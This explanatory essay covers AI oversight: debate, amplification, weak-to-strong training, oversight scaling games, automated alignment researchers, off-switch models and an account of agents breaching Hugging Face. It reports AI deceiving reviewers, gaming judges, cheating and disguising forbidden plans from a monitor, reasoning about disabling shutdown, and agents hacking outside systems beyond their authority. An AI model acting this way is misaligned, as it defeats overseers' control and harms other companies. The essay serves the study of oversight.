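There is also a dispute over OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to a preprint reported by The Indian Express, the Lean proof did not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, the theorem could still be true, since Lean may have checked a different, valid proof. But a mathematician who read the paper to learn why the theorem holds might be studying an argument that doesn't work.

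For the other manuscripts, reviewers have to read the mathematics themselves. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each of the 419 results without a formal proof, checking them all would take more than eight working years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, objected to expecting researchers to do this work unpaid, especially when the authors may not have written the proofs for people to read.

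Reviewers used to save time by judging the writing first. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would usually also be a terrible mathematical writer who emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". Suppose half of all submitted proofs are correct, and that people write 80% of the correct ones well but only 20% of the wrong ones. A well-written proof then has an 80% chance of being correct. If an AI writes 95% of its proofs well whether or not they are correct, a well-written one has only a 50% chance. A reviewer who still relies on the writing will accept many bad proofs, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive her.

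### When nobody can define a correct answer

Outside mathematics, people can rarely state what they want in one line. Programmers can use Lean to prove that software meets a specification, and con-leche shows how well this can work. People can trust it without reading most of its code because they have a simple requirement, that it never accepts a false proof. But a hospital that wanted a program for scheduling operations would have to specify how to handle emergencies, exhausted surgeons and patients who don't arrive. An AI could prove that its program met the specification, and the program could still be dangerous because the specification left out a case.

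Programmers more often run tests, which check whether a program gives the expected result for particular inputs. This is quick, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, cite a 2025 experiment in which David Rein gave AI models programming tasks with automatic tests. The programs that passed were often still unfit for use. A program can pass every test while being insecure, or so badly organised that the next programmer cannot safely change it. An experienced reviewer may notice these problems, but only by reading the code, which takes much longer than running the tests.

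Relins and Birks, who are mainly concerned with policing, argue that earlier AI tools had a definite standard of success. A face-recognition system either matches the right person or it doesn't, so the police can calculate its error rate and see whether it is higher for some ethnic groups. But a police force that asks a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement has no settled standard for a correct summary. Every sentence in the summary could be true even if it left out that the witness had been unsure.

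Police forces usually rely on expert evaluation and on a person who reviews each output. Relins and Birks think both safeguards depend on conditions that general-purpose AI removes, and that its fluent explanations only appear to provide transparency. They recommend that police stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. Their paper is a preprint that makes an argument about human review but doesn't measure how well reviewers perform. It may also overstate the contrast with existing practice, since police officers' summaries have no agreed standard of correctness either, and sergeants still review them.

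The stronger reason for concern is how long proper review takes. Suppose a witness statement takes an hour to read, and the AI's one-page summary takes two minutes. A reviewer who reads only the summary can notice that it is confusing, but not that it omits something important. To find an omission, she has to read the whole statement, which is most of the work of writing a summary herself. Checking a summary, unlike checking a solved sudoku, is hardly easier than writing one, so the police save time only to the extent that they skip the check.

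Training a model on human approval can make the problem worse, because it rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a text and its solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of its answers as correct, including more of its wrong ones. The models were far weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the incentive to look right exists wherever developers train on approval and reviewers make mistakes.

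An organisation might not notice that its reviewers are approving more wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and reviewers approve 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 88.5% of its answers overall, and 3.4% of those are wrong. Now suppose that training makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 60% of them, while its accuracy stays the same. The approval rate rises to 91.5%, so a developer who measured only approval would think the model had improved, but the share of approved answers that are wrong nearly doubles, to 6.6%.

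More accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be those reviewers find hardest to see, like the false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

A police force could measure the problem by having officers compare a random sample of summaries with the full statements. If 5% of 1,000 summaries leave out something important, a careful review of 100 should find about five of them. The force would learn roughly how reliable the AI is, but about 45 bad summaries would remain among the 900 that nobody had checked. Sampling is therefore more useful for deciding whether to use the AI than for protecting the person in a particular case.

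The force could also ask for work in a form that is easier to check. If the AI had to link every sentence of a summary to a passage in the witness statement, a reviewer could quickly catch an invented detail. She would still have to read the whole statement, or get help from another AI, to find what the summary had left out.

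## Whether AI systems can help people oversee stronger ones

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker overseers, usually with help from AI, supervise stronger systems. People judge small pieces of work that they understand, and AI does the rest. For example, a police officer with no time to read a whole witness statement could have one AI summarize it and ask a second to find anything important that the summary left out. If the second AI pointed to a missing sentence, she could look it up in the statement and decide whether it mattered.

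Developers mainly want these methods for training, because overseers who approve bad answers teach a model to produce more of them. AI help could prevent this, but the helper may be as capable as the system it checks, and people need a reason to trust the helper.

### Breaking a question into parts

A city that has to choose between two designs for a transit system could wait ten years to see how well one works, but that is too slow to train an AI on. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use this example to explain a method they call iterated amplification:

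1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an overall judgement.
4. Developers train the AI to give that judgement directly.
5. The person uses the improved AI to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first the AI's answers are useless and the person does all the work. Later the AI alone can handle questions that once needed a person working with several copies of the AI. If the person always splits a question into five, an answer four levels deep rests on 625 small questions, far more than anyone could consider alone. The person also decides how to weigh cost against comfort, and the AI is supposed to learn those values along with the facts.

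But an AI that gets 99.9% of the small questions right will get all 625 right only about 54% of the time. A comparison of transit systems can still be useful with a few wrong answers in it, but a few errors may invalidate a long chain of reasoning.

The method also assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues did not test this, because a hand-written program did the splitting in their experiments. The AI learned five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. It remained unknown whether people could do the splitting for a transit system.

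### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which one said more true and useful things, and developers train both to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In this short example of a debate, an AI's lie fails. The AI claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The rules require the AI to say how many are in each half of the range. Its opponent picks the half with the false count, and the AI must then split that half in two and give a count for each part.

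| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Claimed for each half | Half the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The AI now has to claim that 51 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 17. She has done six small sums and checked one number. If the AI had put its extra prime somewhere else, its opponent would have steered the debate to that number instead. If the AI had given the correct answer, 18, no challenge would have worked. A debate about the first trillion numbers would take only about 40 steps.

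Irving and colleagues use a similar example to explain their main theoretical result. In computer science, a task usually counts as manageable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A judge limited to manageable tasks can check a completed sudoku but cannot work out the best opening move in Go. By judging a perfectly played debate, she could settle any question that a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, even if the computer needed longer than the age of the universe. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of points she must check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so she would need to inspect very little of the debate.

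The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best argument, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. They worry that real judges may reject a true argument because it contradicts what they already believe. A debate about advanced mathematics might also end in a step that is simple but uses words the judge has never seen.

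The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that could see only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. However, the AIs couldn't lie about what a pixel showed, while people judging a real debate often have no guarantee that the evidence they are shown is accurate.

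### A flaw that neither side can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI writes a large change to a company's software, and another reviews it and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The two AIs trace the disagreement step by step until it depends only on which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

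AI review works only if the reviewer can find the mistake. An AI defending a false claim can break it into parts so difficult that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

An argument might have 100 steps, all of which must be true for it to hold. Suppose one is false, but neither AI can identify it. The original rules require the opponent to challenge a particular step, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one.

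In prover–estimator debate, the AI making the argument is the prover, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each step. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step. In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover cannot show that any of these figures is too low, since it doesn't know where the false step is either. But if the steps are independent, an argument with 100 of them has only a 37% chance of being right, so the estimator wins.

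But some true arguments will lose in the same way. Even if all 100 steps were true, the prover might be unable to show that 99% was too low for any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for a true claim only if the prover can find a "stable" argument, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. Software tests can provide such an argument. If each of five independent tests would reveal a bug 80% of the time, all five would miss it 0.03% of the time. If the estimator thinks each test would reveal it only 70% of the time, that figure rises only to 0.24%.

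The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This is safe but could make the method less useful, since people would lose some correct answers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem shows that an honest estimator needs only about as much computing power as a dishonest prover, but not that training would make real models honest.

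### Critics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler arrangement at Google DeepMind. One AI solved a mathematics problem, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker AI judge decided whether to accept it. The solver earned a reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the problems' known answers only to measure the results.

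Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, and by the middle of training nearly all its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the known answers. The critic thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training with a fallible judge instead of the known answers.

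That gain is only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which is more useful. A developer without an answer key can't tell when a model has started to get worse, and so needs a method that stays reliable for a long time.

However, the critic did not become honest. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers had to cap its criticisms at 150 words, which also made subtle errors harder to explain. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply reduced the damage.

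A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested critics that had no special training and, according to Kenton and colleagues, found that these critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied a different approach, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels examples, and developers train a stronger model on the labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that surpasses them. The strong model may outperform the weak one because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and needs the labels mainly to learn what people want from it.

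This should work best when the teacher's mistakes are random. If a weak model labels 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its errors follow no pattern, a student that gets 95% right will agree with the labels only about 77% of the time. But if the teacher wrongly approves every answer that sounds confident, the student may learn to approve them too. It will then agree with the labels more often even though its accuracy has fallen. Irving and colleagues had already noted that training on labels can remove only unsystematic errors.

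*EnsemW2S* (2024) reports better results from combining several weak models into one teacher. Combining them can cancel out mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes they share.

### People as judges

To find out whether debate helps a weaker judge, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. Early experiments created this gap by letting only the debaters read a text. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

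*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy matters as a baseline because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, it resembles how people already use AI, getting one model's answer and deciding whether to accept it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong.

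The two best-known studies are from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a text that the judges could not see. The debates helped both people and weaker models choose the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

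*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that hiding a text from the judge leaves her ability to reason intact, while a future overseer's problem will be that the AI reasons better than she does. A weak AI judge may not imitate that problem well either, because it may be too poor at following arguments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test without a hidden text. The researchers asked 507 people about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, and some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the subject.

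People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so even people who switched answers at random would have improved. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 members, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. The two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points. Carro and colleagues report that a similar 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues found smaller gains, with judges who were more accurate to begin with.

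Combining several people's answers worked better. When small groups voted after the debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more, they were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. Discussing the debate with each other didn't improve their accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. An overseer could accept those judgements and send the rest to somebody else, though only 28% of the judgements were that confident.

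The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges:

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (could be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (could be chance) |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Most of these models could probably have answered correctly without a debate, so debate could help them little and could lead them to switch to wrong answers. The small model did worst, which suggests that a judge needs a certain level of ability before debate helps.

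The questions were also fairly simple. Judges had to recognise a true statement about an unfamiliar subject, but they didn't have to follow reasoning that was beyond them. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. So although the study removes the hidden text, it doesn't show what would happen with an AI that reasons much better than its judge.

### How success changes with the gap

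*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the capability gap between an overseer and its opponent affects oversight. The researchers had AI models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini". Every model played both roles against the others. The researchers used the results to give each model two ratings per game on the Elo scale used in chess, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, to see how much each skill improves as models become more capable.

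Whether greater capability helped the overseer or its opponent more depended on the game. In debate, where the judge was the overseer, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. When models hid malicious behaviour in computer code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models wrote more attacks that worked, not because their attacks were harder to spot.

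Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate the chance of overseeing a system with a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's. They assumed that oversight would happen in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Adding stages makes each gap smaller and easier to handle, but every stage has to succeed. The table uses the number of stages that gives the best result in each game.

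| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one secret enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | choose the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate means that it gave almost no protection at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate seems to do far better than the other games, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes it as the most successful of the four, but random play almost never wins in the other three. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, towards 50% in debate.

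These figures come from extending fitted curves, and nobody observed a complete series of stages. The games are also simplified, and the researchers told the models to misbehave. The exact percentages are therefore much less reliable than the finding that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, at a rate that depends on the task. A developer who showed that overseers could manage a 400-point gap in one kind of work would still have to test every other kind.

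### Overseers with the same blind spots

The methods so far often use one AI to catch another's mistakes, but Goel and colleagues objected in 2025 that this works poorly if both make the same ones. Leading models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so a reviewer may miss an error for the same reason the first model made it. The developers of Lean could reduce a similar risk by having people write proof checkers independently, but few organisations can build a leading AI model from scratch.

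Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges by instructing some of them to hold a false belief about the subject, then having the whole panel read a debate and discuss it. Panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not reliably more accurate with seven judges than with three. Judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, judges who disagreed with the other two gave up their view 26% of the time when it was correct and 18% of the time when it was false.

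Mixing different models and giving them different personas helped. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell slightly. The researchers planted the false beliefs, so the result shows how a panel handles a shared error but not how often real models share one. Models from different companies could still share errors that nobody planted.

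Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their AI judge and solver had similar designs and training. A person judging a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways than the AI judge did.

### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI can help people judge answers, it might also help developers improve how they train models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing the results.

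People first chose several public tests for each problem. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvement on these tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also kept one test secret from the agents and rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at general tasks.

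The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on the secret tests, and usually worked on larger models too. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea for each problem. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The results do show that agents can search through methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

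The agents also sometimes cheated, and a monitor caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from attempts where cheating was caught.

The objection about shared blind spots applies here because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cheating by agents based on the same model. If the model cheats in ways it doesn't recognise as cheating, the true rate is higher than 2.4%. The secret tests protect better, because they would show that a method doesn't work even if the monitor missed the cheating.

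A further experiment came closer to having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten problems to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on this same kind of audit, so the score is weaker evidence than success on a secret test would be. The stronger model was also only slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on a general index of AI ability.

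None of this work hid text from an overseer, so one objection to the debate experiments does not apply to it. But the agents succeeded at tasks whose results people could measure quickly and easily. Designing a better form of scalable oversight is research that is hard to supervise, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to such research. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous there, because flawed human judgement would let their errors through.

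When each model in a series checks the next, a hidden flaw in the first could pass to all the others, so someone also has to make sure the first can be trusted. In this study, people chose the problems and approved the tests, although AI models graded some of the answers. That gives people a reason to trust the results on deception or flattery, which they knew to look for. But a problem that first appears in a more capable model would have no test, so the agents would have nothing to improve and their overseers might not know that a test was missing.

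## Whether oversight matters more as capability grows

Even with AI helpers, oversight takes people's time and sometimes blocks good work. As AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so overseers have less to catch. But people also give better systems more work and more access, so each remaining mistake can do more damage. Whether oversight becomes more or less valuable depends on which of these effects is larger.

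### What a review is worth

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to change its software, and reviewers approve or block each change. Let N be the number of changes, p the share that are seriously wrong, d the share of those that reviewers catch, and C the cost of each one that gets through. Reviewers also block a share f of the good changes, and each of these blocks costs B. Compared with letting every change through, review is worth

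N[pdC − (1 − p)fB]

The first term is the damage that reviewers prevent per change, and the second is what they lose by blocking good work. The table gives three invented cases. In all three, reviewers block 5% of good changes and lose 10 for each one they block.

| Case | Changes | Seriously wrong | Share of those caught | Cost of each | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 100 | 1,110 |
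| Better agent, same work | 10,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 100 | −2,975 |
| Better agent, riskier work | 10,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 1,000 | 15,025 |

With the early agent, reviewers catch 16 of 20 bad changes, which saves 1,600, and block 49 good ones, which costs 490. The better agent's error rate is a quarter as high, but it makes ten times as many changes and its mistakes are harder to spot. Reviewers now catch 20 of 50 bad changes, which saves 2,000, but they also block about 498 good ones, which costs 4,975, so the company would do better without reviewers. In the third case, the agent works on the customer payment system, where a bad change costs ten times as much, so the same 20 catches save 20,000.

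Better AI can therefore make routine review wasteful and high-stakes review more valuable. Review pays for itself when

C > (1 − p)fB / (pd)

The stakes must exceed about 31 to justify reviewing the early agent's work and about 249 to justify reviewing the better one's. The threshold is about eight times higher for the better agent because its mistakes are rarer and harder to catch. If the stakes stay at 100, its reviewers could break even only by catching 99.5% of the bad changes or by blocking no more than about 2% of the good ones.

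Most companies have a mix of work. If 1,000 of the better agent's 10,000 changes affect payments and the rest are ordinary, reviewing all 10,000 loses 1,175, while reviewing only the payment changes gains about 1,500.

The formula leaves out reviewers' pay. If each review costs 1, the gain in the first case falls from 1,110 to 110. Blocking good work may cost more as AI improves, because the work is worth more. If B rises from 10 to 30 in the third case, the gain drops to 5,075. The formula also assumes the company could absorb every loss, which is wrong for a mistake that would ruin it.

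The company also has to know how often its agent is wrong. If it stops all review because mistakes are rare, it won't notice when they become more common. Even in the second case, it should keep checking a random sample.

### The off-switch game

Review works only if the AI accepts the result. An agent with a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that the agent's uncertainty about the goal could remove this reason.

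In a game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the system off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because she allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. The system therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the system is.

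Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. Now suppose the system is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the system should wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a system that would otherwise act gains from waiting only if the human is wrong less often than the system would be. As systems become more accurate, they therefore have less reason to wait, even if people's judgment gets no worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which they say should not let the child switch it off.

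Higher stakes have the opposite effect, as they do with review. If the harm from the bad outcome is 100 instead of 10, the system that is 95% sure should wait for any human who errs less than about 34% of the time.

Developers could make a system wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that the human is the system's only source of information about the goal. If the system had another source, it might do better to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

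### When the AI knows more than the human

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows, which would not be true of a superhuman system. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an AI can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

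| User's system | Running code for the old version | Running code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the user's best policy is to say yes when she has the new version and no when she has the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the code for the old version without asking and asks only about the code for the new version. The AI then asks only when a mistake could crash the computer, since a mistake with the old version's code would do little harm.

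Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to wait for the human if it observes everything relevant that she does. A superhuman system would therefore have a reason to wait only if the human knew something it didn't, most likely what she wants. An AI that can pass on everything it has observed can leave the decision to her without losing anything, but a superhuman system may know more than anyone could take in. In some versions of the game, giving the human more information even makes the AI defer less.

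### When the system is wrong about its own goal

All these calculations rely on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose it is 95% sure that an action is good, but it has misunderstood its goal and the true chance is 50%. The human errs 10% of the time. The system calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 4. The system can't discover this by repeating the calculation, because it would start from the same mistaken 95% estimate.

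A system that waits anyway loses 0.5 if its estimate was right and gains 4 if it was wrong in this way. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of such a misunderstanding is more than one in nine. An off switch exists mainly for systems that have gone wrong, whose calculations are the least reliable.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how much this kind of error matters. When people sometimes give bad orders, a system that correctly infers what they want can do better than one that obeys every order. But in simulations where the system's model left out things people cared about, it could do worse than a system that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the system obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

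Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the system follows every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the system should go on obeying. They think that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that developers should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that even this depends on too many things being right. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the system count the −50 as +54. A system with this error takes the risky action even if the human orders it to shut down, because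 it calculates that carrying on is better. The loss of 50 then occurs in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. This is more than the best possible gain of 2, so people would do better not to use the system at all.

The result changes if programmers make the system shut down whenever someone tells it to, whatever it calculates. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. This fails if the system can find a way to avoid the switch. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, and a system with no incentive to remove it. He also shows that a trial period could fail, because a system that can't tell two actions apart would believe it was predicting the human's choices perfectly and then carry on taking the wrong action.

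Later work still needs strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of the kind Carey criticises will respect shutdown under certain conditions, including that the human never asks for a shutdown needlessly and that the system knows what the human has observed.

These arguments are much stronger for obeying orders to stop than for obeying orders in general. Stopping usually loses only the benefit of the action, though not always, as with a surgical robot halfway through an operation. A system that obeyed every order would carry out harmful ones too, so it would be as dangerous as the worst person able to give it orders.

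### What happened when agents ignored their limits

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

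OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks through cheating, but attacked Hugging Face because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found them. It did not, so they attacked "for no improvement on evaluation score". One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but that it still had a goal to reach. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a third told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. These agents were not playing the off-switch game, but the case shows how a system can recognise that it may be exceeding its authority and still carry on because it is mistaken about what counts as success.

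OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, the security team opened an investigation after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It repaired the system, and testing resumed.
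- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, ten days after the agents had first broken into an outside system.

Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days before that last alert. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found they already had been.

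The catch rate d in the formula therefore depends on whether somebody notices a problem, understands what it means and acts on it. If a company notices 80% of dangerous incidents, understands 70% of those and acts on 70% of the ones it understands, it stops only 39% overall. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, although others in the company had seen it.

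Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. All these incidents happened in tests, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how much harm a failure can do. An AI that fails a test normally harms nobody, but these agents could harm other companies.

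*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment at the other extreme, in which an AI made frequent but cheap mistakes. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Paying someone to approve every price would probably have cost more than the mistakes did, while a spending limit would have prevented the worst of them.

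### Limits of human attention

If one person had to approve all 10,000 of the better agent's changes in an eight-hour day, she would have less than three seconds for each. The company could hire more reviewers, but rarer mistakes cause a separate problem. When reviewers block a change, they are right about a quarter of the time with the early agent but only about 4% of the time with the better one. A reviewer whose objections are nearly always wrong will probably object less and so catch fewer real mistakes.

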